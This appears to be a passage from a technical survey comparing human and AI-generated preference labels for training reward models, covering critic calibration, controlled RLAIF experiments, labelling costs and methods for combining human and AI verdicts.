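Recalibration is the obvious remedy, and Afrin and Shihab mainly asked whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. It often did not. A Platt fit from a different task did harm in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling, a simpler fit that divides the log-odds by a single number, did harm in only 9% of cases when they fitted it on 16 labels from the task itself.

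A critic's average score and the share of answers that are correct aren't enough to tell whether a calibration correction fitted on one task will work on another. Suppose that on each of two tasks, a critic gives half the answers a 0.9 probability of being correct and the other half 0.1, and that half the answers are correct. The average score and the share of correct answers are then both 0.5 on each task. On the first task, 90% of the answers scored 0.9 and 10% of those scored 0.1 are correct, so the critic is perfectly calibrated. On the second, those percentages are reversed, so every probability is off by 0.8.

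Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, without further assumptions, no procedure with labels only from the old task can guarantee calibration on the new one. Such a procedure must have a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one task in some pairs that its data cannot distinguish. A developer who recalibrates a critic on summaries and then uses it to label medical advice therefore needs at least a few trusted labels for medical advice.

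### Critics trained to give probabilities

Researchers can also train a critic to give better probabilities in the first place. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, did this with two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The critic states a probability p that answer B is better, and a label y records the choice as 1 for B or 0 for A. The reward is based on the Brier score:

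reward = 1 − (p − y)²

If 70% of the labels favour B, the critic earns an average reward of 0.79 by stating 0.7, but only 0.70 by stating 1. It therefore does best by stating the true share.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, supplied the labels, adopting a randomly chosen persona for each vote to imitate a varied population. Li and colleagues compared two ways of using 50,000 votes: reinforcement learning on one vote for each of 50,000 prompts, and imitation training on the average of ten votes for each of 5,000. Reinforcement learning gave the lower Brier score for both models, which they attribute to the greater variety of prompts. Because the training method also differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of prompt variety.

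| Critic | ECE, Gemma | Brier, Gemma | ECE, Qwen | Brier, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12.9% | 0.142 | 21.0% | 0.213 |
| Same, after temperature scaling | 8.3% | 0.122 | 15.3% | 0.165 |
| Imitation, ten votes per prompt | 9.7% | 0.126 | 13.4% | 0.139 |
| Reinforcement learning, one vote per prompt | 8.8% | 0.095 | 10.2% | 0.110 |

For Gemma, temperature scaling gave a slightly lower ECE than reinforcement learning, without changing any verdicts. Reinforcement learning had the better Brier score because it also improved the verdicts, raising agreement with the majority of Gemini's votes from 80.7% to 87.1%.

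These scores also appear to treat the majority of Gemini's ten votes as the outcome. If they used individual votes instead, each critic's score would exceed its squared error from the vote share by the same amount, but the reported differences vary between critics. If the majority was the outcome, a critic that predicted the vote shares perfectly, which was the aim of training, would look underconfident.

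Li and colleagues checked their critics against people on 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had each labelled. The Gemma critic trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. They reported no ECE for this test. The experiment shows that training can bring one AI model's probabilities closer to another's votes, but not how closely those votes reflect disagreement among people.

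### Reward models with mixed sources of labels

Most public reward models learn from a mixture of human and AI judgements. Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best of four answers. They used a softmax to turn the four scores into probabilities, so scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the top answer a probability of 0.61. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises that probability to 0.85, so two models with identical accuracy can have very different expected calibration errors (ECEs).

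The more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated. The link was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that confidence is a poorer guide in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong. Part of the overall link may be arithmetic, because if every model gave its top choice a probability near 1, each model's ECE would be close to its error rate, and more accurate models would therefore have lower ECE. The researchers do not separate models by the source of their labels.

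The same arithmetic affects the results in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which trained a model on public preference pairs and then on labels that marked answers as good, normal or bad. An AI model produced most of these labels, with some manual correction. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped the model's scores into the same three levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked.

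| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence if overconfident throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, no reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% | 96.3% |
| Trained on preference pairs | 81.0% | 10.6% | 91.7% |
| Trained on quality levels as well | 90.9% | 5.2% | 96.1% |

ECE fell by four fifths between the first row and the last, but the implied confidence hardly changed, so the final model may have become better calibrated simply by being right more often. It had also trained on the kind of quality levels used in the test. These figures don't describe Bradley-Terry margins, because they concern the probability that an answer is "good" rather than the probability that people prefer it to another answer.

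*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used feedback from real conversations. Users' follow-up messages sometimes reveal whether the last answer was good, but few do so openly. In a sample of 10,000, about 17% were negative, 1% positive and the rest neutral. An AI model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the messages by satisfaction, which produced 186,000 training examples. The labels are therefore an AI model's interpretation of human feedback.

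The researchers then tested WildReward on RM-Bench, where a reward model must choose the better of two answers. They fitted a two-parameter Platt correction on half of the pairs and measured an ECE of 2.8% on the other half. ArmoRM, an older public reward model, had an ECE of 8.8%, but the comparison is fair only if its margins received the same correction. WildReward's low ECE shows that the size of its margins is informative, and keeping only the half of pairs with the largest margins raised accuracy to 87%. The ECE does not show how well calibrated the raw margins were, or how well the correction would work on other data.

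### Why the results cannot be ranked

The main results differ in nearly every respect that affects calibration:

| Measurement | Source of training labels | Reference labels | Recalibrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, reward models | Crowdworkers | Same crowdworkers | No | Plot only |
| Bai and colleagues, 52B critic | None (prompted) | Researchers | No | Plot only |
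| Tian and colleagues, Qwen3-235B | None (prompted) | Correct answers | No | ECE 11.8%, Brier 0.16 |
| Tian and colleagues, GPT-4o | None (prompted) | Correct answers | No | ECE 39.3%, Brier 0.40 |
| Afrin and Shihab, eight small critics | None (prompted) | Mostly automatic rules | No | Mean Brier 0.414 |
| Li and colleagues, Gemma, token probabilities | None (prompted) | Gemini votes | No | ECE 12.9%, Brier 0.142 |
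| Li and colleagues, Gemma, temperature scaling | None (prompted) | Gemini votes | Yes | ECE 8.3%, Brier 0.122 |
| Li and colleagues, Gemma, reinforcement learning | Gemini votes | Gemini votes | No | ECE 8.8%, Brier 0.095 |
| Thies and colleagues, public reward models | Various | Best of four answers | No | Plot only |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, final model | Public pairs, mostly AI quality levels | Levels checked by GPT-4o and people | No | ECE 5.2% |
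| Peng and colleagues, WildReward | Users' messages, sorted by AI | RM-Bench answers | Yes | ECE 2.8% |

The gap between WildReward's 2.8% and GPT-4o's 39.3% is hard to interpret because the first was measured after a correction fitted on the same benchmark, and the second was measured on pairs chosen to be deceptive. The rows with the most human involvement don't provide a standard for the others either, since the crowdworker result has no number.

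A lower ECE would not necessarily mean better labels, even on the same data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) added noise to the labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. Their ECE fell as the noise increased. Random errors shrink the margins, which lowers the ECE of a model that would otherwise be overconfident. A reward model trained on human labels could therefore have a lower ECE than one trained on AI labels because people made more random mistakes. Comparing the models' accuracy and Brier scores would help reveal this.

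The calculation can also mislead. Many data sets list the preferred answer first. If researchers always use the probability of that answer as the prediction, the outcome is always 1, and a correct forecast of 0.7 counts as an error of 0.3. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* warns against this. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the probability of whichever answer the model rates higher.

Small samples also inflate ECE. Afrin and Shihab treated ECE as a secondary measure because they had just 24 answers, sorted into four groups of six. With groups that small, a perfectly calibrated critic that always gave a probability of 0.7 would have an average ECE of about 15% from chance alone.

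### The nearest thing to a matched comparison

A direct test would collect both human and AI labels for the same set of pairs. Researchers would train two copies of the same reward model, one on each set of labels, and measure both against new human labels, ideally from several people per pair. They would report ECE, the Brier score and accuracy, before and after recalibrating both models in the same way. Lee and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model for their experiments on summaries, but the results they gave were for accuracy.

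The closest published result comes from another field. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (2024) studies games in which one player sends written messages to influence another's decision. The researchers trained models to predict human players' choices, some on data from people and others on data from language models playing the same games. Every model trained only on AI-generated data had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than those trained on human data, even with data from 1,024 simulated players.

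This is evidence that training on AI substitutes can give a model the wrong probabilities for human behaviour. It is weaker evidence about RLAIF, because the language models made their own choices as players rather than labelling pairs of answers that people had also labelled. In the same experiment, though, models trained on human and AI-generated data together were better calibrated than those trained on the human data alone.

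## Controlled experiments: training on AI labels and on human labels

To find out which labels produce the better model, researchers can train two policies from the same starting point, one on human labels and the other on an AI critic's labels for the same pairs of answers. People then compare the two policies' answers. The best-known experiment of this kind found the policies about equal, and a smaller one found the policy trained on human labels better.

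### Google's experiment on three tasks

Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model for the policies and the reward models, and the largest as the critic. They used existing sets of human-labelled pairs, about 92,000 for summaries and more than 40,000 each for helpful and harmless replies. For each task, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on the critic's labels, then ran reinforcement learning with each reward model under the same settings.

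Human raters ranked the policies' outputs for each prompt from best to worst, without ties. For harmlessness, they instead marked each reply as harmless or harmful, because many replies were equally safe. Three raters judged each of about 2,000 sets of outputs across all the experiments.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, corrected for length |
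|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-label policy beats supervised baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human-label policy beats supervised baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI-label policy beats human-label policy | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Before the correction, none of the differences between the two trained policies was statistically significant, but a small difference could still exist. A comparison on 500 prompts, for example, would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

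The length correction matters more for the comparisons with the baseline. Summaries averaged 164 characters for the AI-label policy, 161 for the human-label policy and 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues modelled how raters' choices depended on relative length, then estimated the win rate for summaries of equal length. This cut the AI-label policy's win rate against the baseline from 71% to 59%. The method is rough, because it moved the win rate between the two trained policies by 3 points although their average lengths differed by only 2%.

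The AI-label policy did better on harmlessness. Raters marked 88% of its replies as harmless, against 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the baseline, and the length correction slightly widened the gap. However, a policy that refused every request would score close to 100% on this measure, so the result does not show that the AI-label policy was the better assistant.

The researchers also read summaries from both policies. The human-label policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age not in the post. The AI-label policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that the post's author had not asked. A blind comparison of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

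The experiment has some limitations. To choose the final version of each policy, Lee and colleagues took four versions with high rewards, had a language model compare them with the baseline, and read about a dozen examples. AI judgement therefore influenced the choice of the human-label policy too. They also tried a fourth data set, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement over the baseline after the length correction.

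### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

The reward models' accuracy on held-out human labels would have predicted a different outcome:

| Task | Human-labelled reward model | AI-labelled reward model | Human ratings of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Equal |
| Helpful replies | 76.0% | 67.8% | No significant difference |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% | AI-label policy more often harmless |

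Part of the gap in accuracy probably comes from the test, which favours a reward model that has learned the original labellers' habits. Scoring both reward models against the rankings of the people who judged the policies would check this. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 8-point gap on helpfulness comes from the labellers' habits and how much from the critic's mistakes.

Accuracy on those pairs may also be a poor guide to how useful a reward model is in training. The test summaries came from OpenAI's older models, whereas the reward model had to score summaries from PaLM 2. Every error also lowers accuracy by the same amount, but choosing the wrong one of two nearly identical summaries harms the policy much less than choosing a false summary over a true one.

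An experiment with the simplest and the best of the labelling prompts from Google's audit supports this explanation:

| | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's agreement with human labels | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Policy beats supervised baseline | 63% | 67% |
| Policy beats the other policy | 41% | 59% |

The less accurate reward model produced the better policy, which beat the other policy 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. The critic's agreement rate correctly predicted the winner, but this is only one pair of policies, and Lee and colleagues caution against generalizing from it. Results also varied between experiments, with the detailed prompt's policy beating the baseline 67% of the time here and 71% in the main experiment.

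The better policy may also owe its success to more extreme labels rather than better ones. In Constitutional AI, written reasoning pushed the critic's probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the same happened here, the detailed prompt gave the reward model larger margins, which rewarded the policy more for moving away from its starting point. The experiment does not separate this effect from an improvement in the critic's choice of summaries.

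Another possibility is that the tasks were easy enough for almost any reasonable reward to work. When Lee and colleagues replaced the largest critic with the smallest, the reward model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 66.4%. The resulting policy still beat the baseline 68% of the time, which was not significantly less than the 71% achieved with the largest critic. After the length correction, both figures were 59%.

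But easy tasks can't fully explain the tie between human and AI labels, because some policies did beat others at summarization. The two labelling prompts produced different results, and so did two ways of using the smallest critic. In d-RLAIF, the critic scores each answer during training. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 74% of the time, or 65% after the length correction. They also preferred it to the policy whose reward model had learned from the same critic's labels, in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after the correction.

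The advantage of direct scoring may come from the reward model's difficulty with new kinds of answer. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that conventional reward models trained on human preferences generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs, while strong LLM judges that reason do better without extra training. The judge in Google's d-RLAIF experiment was small, though, so direct scoring may have succeeded there more because it skipped the reward model than because the judge was better.

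### Why equal policies do not imply equal calibration

Lee and colleagues did not compare the calibration of the two reward models, and their training settings made the trained policies a poor test of it. They weighted the reward by 0.95 and the penalty for drifting from the baseline by 0.05. In the formula from the first section, this gives a penalty weight β of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. In the policy that maximises the penalised reward, a margin of m therefore multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^(19m).

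| Share of people preferring A | Calibrated margin | Effect on the odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | multiplied by about 2,200 |
| 73% | 1.0 | multiplied by about 180 million |

In either case, a policy that started out writing A and B equally often would end up writing A almost every time. An overconfident critic that ranked the answers correctly would therefore lead to nearly the same choice as a calibrated one. Real training stops before this theoretical optimum, so margins can still affect how fast the policy moves. Even so, equal human ratings are much stronger evidence about the reward models' rankings than about their probabilities.

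### Constitutional AI's crowdworker comparisons

Anthropic's earlier comparison had seemed to favour AI labels more strongly. Crowdworkers chatted with pairs of assistants and chose the better reply at each turn. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of their models. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another from the difference between their ratings.

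The assistants trained with AI harmlessness labels were more harmless at a given level of helpfulness than those trained only on human labels. Having the critic reason before labelling seemed to make the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

But the human-labelled assistant was tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on, because the instructions to crowdworkers had changed. Bai and colleagues had originally asked workers only to choose the more harmless reply, and they suspect that this made the human training labels favour evasion. In the new tests, they asked workers to choose the less evasive reply when both were equally harmless. They had also designed the AI-labelled assistant to explain its objections instead of evading the question.

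The human-labelled assistant's harmlessness rating fell late in training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to growing evasiveness. But the assistant became less harmful according to scores from a separate language model, trained to predict how harmful people would find a conversation. The falling rating may reflect raters' dislike of evasive replies rather than an increase in harmful ones.

The workers also differed: most of the earlier labels came from workers on Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk, while workers from Surge AI judged the new assistants. The policies also began from different models, because the AI-labelled assistant had already gone through a round of self-criticism. To isolate the effect of the labels, Anthropic would have needed to have people relabel the harmlessness data under the new instructions, and then to train both policies from the same model.

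Google's harmlessness experiment avoids some of these problems because both policies started from the same model and used the same pairs. But it also used Anthropic's older human labels, so it does not show how well new human labels with better instructions would have worked.

### An experiment in which human labels did better

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a system for testing training methods with simulated human feedback. To check the simulation, the researchers trained versions of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on different labels for answers to 10,000 instructions. They trained all the policies below with PPO. Crowdworkers then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with answers from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

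| Source of preference labels | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 50% |
| None (supervised baseline) | 44% |
| Simulated annotators with added noise | 43% |

The human-label policy's lead over the GPT-4 policy is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not just chance. Measuring how often GPT-4 agrees with human annotators would not have predicted this lead, because the best GPT-4 prompts matched the majority of three annotators up to 68% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. GPT-4 was also more consistent than people. Its repeated labels differed from its own majority about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people.

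The choice of judges may have helped the human-label policy. The crowdworkers who supplied the training labels and those who judged the policies came from the same small pool, which the researchers had selected for agreement with their own choices. A policy trained on that group's preferences, including any liking for longer answers, had an advantage when the same group judged it. Google trained its human-label policies on labels that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier, so they probably had less of this advantage. The two experiments also differ in their tasks, models and amounts of data, and no one has established which difference changed the result.

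The simulated annotators combined several models and prompts, and the researchers added random errors to make the labels vary more like people's. The policy trained on these labels did no better than the supervised baseline, apparently because 10,000 comparisons were too few for the random errors to cancel out. The number of simulated annotators may also have contributed, since the GPT-4 policy learned from a single prompt.

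### Good policies from a critic that often disagrees with people

Small differences in the labels mattered in AlpacaFarm, but they may not always matter. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, found that even a critic with low agreement with human labels could produce a policy as good as one trained on those labels. They trained OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, on human preferences from part of Anthropic's data, then had it label the remaining pairs. They used direct preference optimisation to train one policy on these labels and another on the original human labels for the same pairs.

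The critic's labels matched the human ones only 60.6% of the time. Yet for policies from 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters, training on the critic's labels gave results close to or better than training on human labels. The main measure was the score from a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human raters. When GPT-4 compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts, neither had a clear advantage.

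The same gold model's scores help explain why frequent disagreement between the critic and the human labels did little harm. The two disagreed on 394 of every 1,000 pairs. The gold model scored the human choice higher on about 219 of these and the critic's choice higher on about 175 (44.3%). By its scores, the human labels were therefore correct on only about 44 more pairs per 1,000 than the critic's.

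Many of the disagreements also involved answers of similar quality. Where the critic and people agreed, the gold model scored the chosen answer 2.27 points above the rejected one on average. Where they disagreed, it scored the critic's choice only 0.36 points below the alternative, and GPT-4's verdicts were less consistent. This suggests that a large difference in agreement can come mainly from comparisons that matter little in training.

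Tao and Li trained a policy only on pairs where the critic contradicted the human label, and its gold score still rose by 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 when they trained on all the critic's labels. Both gains are measured from a model with no fine-tuning, and the method first trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers. Imitating either answer in a pair could teach a raw model to behave like an assistant, so the 1.79-point gain does not show that learning the opposite of people's preferences is useful.

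This experiment is also less independent of human labels than Google's. The critic learned from human preferences before it labelled anything, so it was more like a small reward model than a prompted critic. It could have learned the labellers' shared preferences while ignoring some of their individual mistakes. Tao and Li found that the critic worked nearly as well when human labels covered only one sixteenth of the data, but no human raters checked the final policies.

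### How much of the gain comes from a stronger critic?

A policy can also improve on its baseline because the baseline learned from poor examples. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this explains most of the reported gains from AI feedback in open models. Commonly, GPT-3.5 wrote the example answers and the stronger GPT-4 provided the preference labels, so training on those labels introduced a better source of information as well as a different training method.

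To separate these effects, they compared several training procedures on the same set of prompts, using base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the usual procedure, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. Its win rate was often more than 10 points higher than that of a model that only imitated GPT-3.5. But models that simply imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better.

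When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the preference labels, the preference stage added little. The same pattern held with Claude in place of GPT-4. In these tests, the model that gave the feedback also judged the final answers, using the same prompt. That should have favoured the policies trained on its preferences, which makes the strong performance of imitating the example answers alone more surprising.

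Suppose, for example, that there are 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. A strong model usually writes answers near the 80th percentile, and the policy near the 40th. Even if the critic scores the policy's answers perfectly, it has few good ones to reward. Imitating the strong model gives the policy better answers directly. In Sharma and colleagues' simulation, imitation achieved a higher average reward even though the critic's labels came from the true reward.

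In Google's experiment, the human-label and AI-label policies started from the same baseline, so the critique does not explain why they tied, but it does affect how we read their gains over that baseline. The summarisation baseline had learned from summaries by Reddit users. Raters preferred the AI-label policy's summaries to those users' summaries 79% of the time, and the human-label policy's 80% of the time. Better example summaries might have produced a stronger baseline and smaller gains for both policies.

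A model can sometimes improve by judging its own answers. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used d-RLAIF to train for helpful replies, with exactly the same model as the critic and the starting policy. People preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time. This result counts against the stronger claim that AI feedback works only when the critic is more capable than the policy, although the experiment did not compare the gain with what imitating a stronger model would have achieved.

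Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People may not have the time, knowledge or incentive to write excellent example answers, but they can still recognise a better answer. Preference training can therefore improve on human-written examples, even if it is less necessary when a model can write excellent ones.

### Later critics and the missing human-label comparison

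Newer critics have narrowed the gap in accuracy that Google found. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested several models on samples of 1,000 comparisons from the same three tasks. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, either scored the two answers separately or compared them directly:

| Method | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama scores each answer | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |
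| Llama compares the answers | 72.8% | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| Google's human-labelled reward models | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |

When Llama scored answers separately, its accuracy was close to that of Google's human-labelled reward models on two tasks and much higher on harmlessness. Those reward models were much smaller, and the test samples differed, so the table can't be used to rank human and AI labels. But the results suggest that the lower accuracy of Google's AI-labelled reward models was not an unavoidable result of using AI feedback.

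The gap between the two ways of using Llama is partly due to how the researchers calculated agreement. They tested direct comparisons in both orders and averaged the agreement rates, so a comparison counted as half an agreement if Llama's choice changed when the answers were swapped. Google instead averaged the critic's probabilities across both orders before calculating agreement. Scoring answers separately avoids the order problem.

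Reward models can also improve for reasons other than the source of their labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports reward models trained on preference data that people and AI curated together. Their agreement with human judgements ranged from 71.0% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 81.2% for one with 8 billion. A policy trained with one of these reward models also beat one trained with an earlier reward model of similar size. The experiment did not include a version trained only on human labels, so it cannot show how much the AI assistance contributed.

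In their 2026 training experiment, Weng and colleagues also did not compare the trained policy with one trained on human labels. Raters preferred the trained policy to its starting model, which is good evidence that the rubric reward was useful.

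## Cost accounts and experiments that mix human and AI labels

Human and AI labels tied in Google's experiments on summaries, so price is the obvious reason to choose AI labels. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. The gap has widened since then, but labels are only part of a developer's costs, and bias in the AI labeller limits how much the extra labels can help.

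### The price of a label

The 2023 estimate uses the summarisation task. The critic's prompt averaged 830 tokens, and the critic wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. Each comparison needed two runs, one for each order of the summaries. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written, so

AI label = 2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06

For the human price, Lee and colleagues used Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words:

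human label = 304 × $0.11 / 50 ≈ $0.67

Google's experiment used PaLM 2 as the critic and human labels from OpenAI's contractors, so neither the GPT-4 price nor the Google Cloud price applies to its labels.

Model prices have fallen since. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 and $50. In autumn 2026 the software developer Simon Willison reported $1.50 and $7.50 for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and $0.10 and $0.50 for both Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The table applies Lee and colleagues' formula to these prices, first with their 61 tokens of reasoning and then with a 2,000-token critique. Token counts vary somewhat between models, so the figures are approximate.

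| Critic | Short reasoning | AI labels for the price of one human label | 2,000-token critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $0.057 | 12 | $0.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.023 | 29 | $0.22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.018 | 37 | $0.17 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $0.0034 | about 200 | $0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.0002 | about 2,900 | $0.002 |

Discounts can lower these prices further. Anthropic's rate card lists Claude Mythos 5.1 at half price for requests sent in batches, which suits labelling because the answers aren't needed immediately. Anthropic also charges $0.20 per million tokens for reusing stored prompt text with Fable 5.2, so a 5,000-token set of judging instructions adds $0.001 to each call instead of $0.04.

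Current human prices are harder to establish. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of the process. A label costs the annotator's hourly rate times the time it takes, so $0.67 would pay for two minutes at $20 an hour. A ten-minute comparison by an expert who charges $100 an hour would cost about $17. Both hourly rates are illustrative, not market prices.

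Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Teams should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, because the buyer and the vendor are still working out what they want. If such a contract delivers 50,000 comparisons and the team discards a fifth of them, each usable label costs $12.50, about 19 times the Google Cloud price.

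### Costs outside the label price

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the costs of training human annotators and setting up AI labelling, as well as the difference between expert and crowd rates. According to Lambert, buyers of human labels also have to write detailed instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases, and vendors may schedule specialist work weeks ahead. The training system must be ready when the labels arrive, because labels on an older model's answers become less useful. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on labels that are never used for a final model.

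Preparing an AI labeller also costs money. Lee and colleagues chose the best prompt for each task by testing on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs that people had already labelled. Buying those labels at $0.67 each would have cost $2,000 to $2,700 per task. Labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,300 at GPT-4's 2023 price, about $1,700 with Fable 5.2, and $21 with Haiku 5.5. With Haiku 5.5, nearly all the expense would therefore come from designing the prompt and checking the results.

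These fixed costs mean that AI labels don't always save money on small jobs. If F is the extra fixed cost of setting up the critic and c is the price per label, AI labelling becomes cheaper once the number of labels exceeds

F / (c_human − c_AI)

Suppose a developer spends $4,000 on staff time and $670 on 1,000 human labels to test a Fable 5.2 critic. If human labelling had no setup cost, the critic would pay for itself after about 7,200 labels. Human labellers also need instructions and training, so the critic would usually pay for itself sooner. If the developer can reuse the critic on later versions of the policy, most of the fixed cost doesn't recur.

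Long critiques can eliminate the price advantage of AI labels. With Fable 5.2, a critique of about 8,200 tokens in each order raises the cost of a label to $0.67. That is long for a critique of a short summary, but a critic checking a long report or a piece of software could easily write that much.

Calling the critic during training can also be expensive. In Google's summarisation experiments, training made eight passes over about 117,000 posts. If the policy writes one summary per post in each pass, a critic that scores every summary makes about 935,000 calls. With Fable 5.2, these would cost about $4,500, assuming a 600-token prompt and a one-token score. Sampling eight answers per prompt, as some training methods do, would raise the cost to $36,000. With one answer per prompt but a 2,000-token critique of each answer, the cost would be about $79,000. Human labels for all 92,000 original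 pairs would cost less, $61,500 at Google Cloud's price.

### How bias limits the saving

More labels reduce random error but leave a critic's consistent errors in place. Suppose a developer has $6,700 to estimate how often people prefer one policy to another, and the true win rate is near 50%. At the 2023 prices, the developer could buy 10,000 human labels or about 111,700 AI labels. With n independent labels, the standard error is √(0.25/n), which gives 0.50 percentage points for the human labels and 0.15 for the AI labels.

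If the human labels come from the right population, their only error here is random. The AI estimate also has a bias b, so its typical error is √(b² + 0.15²), which equals the human estimate's 0.50 when b is about 0.48 points. A critic that shifts the win rate by half a point therefore cancels the benefit of having 11 times as many labels.

Cheaper AI labels barely change the result. At Haiku 5.5's price, $6,700 buys nearly 30 million labels and the random error almost disappears, but the tolerable bias rises only from 0.48 to 0.50 points. Beyond a certain number of AI labels, reducing the bias helps a developer more than buying more labels.

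| Critic's bias | Human labels with the same typical error as unlimited AI labels | Their cost at $0.67 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,500 | $1,675 |
| 2 points | 625 | $419 |
| 5 points | 100 | $67 |

The illustration is about measuring a win rate. Training can still work with a bias that is the same for every answer, but not with a preference for length or style.

Developers can estimate the effect of length on the critic's verdicts and subtract it without collecting human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this can make results worse. On a set of machine-written summaries, people rated longer summaries higher, with a correlation of 0.79 between length and rating, and removing the effect of length made it harder to find the best summaries. On another set, with seven answers per prompt and rankings from GPT-4, the correction lowered the share of the top two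 answers recovered from 58% to 52%. It helped on a set where the critic favoured length but people did not. The critic's verdicts alone don't show which case applies, so a developer needs some trusted labels.

### How many human labels a critic can save

A developer can also combine the two kinds of label, using a small human sample to correct a large number of AI verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. They consider the estimation of a model's average score, such as its share of correct answers or its win rate. The method that they analyse, prediction-powered inference, uses

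estimate = H + λ · (C_all − C_sample)

where H is the average human score on the sample, C_sample is the critic's average score on the same answers, and C_all is its average on the much larger set. The weight λ determines how far the critic's verdicts adjust the human average. The estimate is unbiased even if the critic is not, because the critic's bias appears in both C_all and C_sample and cancels out.

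Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are good, and that the critic classifies good and bad answers correctly 80% of the time. It approves 68% of all answers, which underestimates the share of good answers by 12 points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the standard error of the estimated share is 1.26 points. Adding unlimited AI verdicts at the best weight, λ = 0.44, reduces it to 1.08 points, about the same as using 1,360 human labels alone. Applying the full adjustment, λ = 1, would raise the standard error to 1.36 points, which is worse than using only the original 1,000 human labels.

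The largest possible multiplication of the human sample depends on the correlation ρ between the human and AI scores:

multiplier ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

For scores of 0 or 1, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit if the human sample is random and the method treats the scores as a black box. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the critic's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. In that case the multiplier is at most 2, so the developer still needs at least half as many human labels as it would without AI verdicts, however many verdicts it collects.

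A favourable case shows why. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right, and its critic is also right 90% of the time. The critic catches every bad answer but also rejects an equal number of good ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes, which gives a multiplier of only 1.8.

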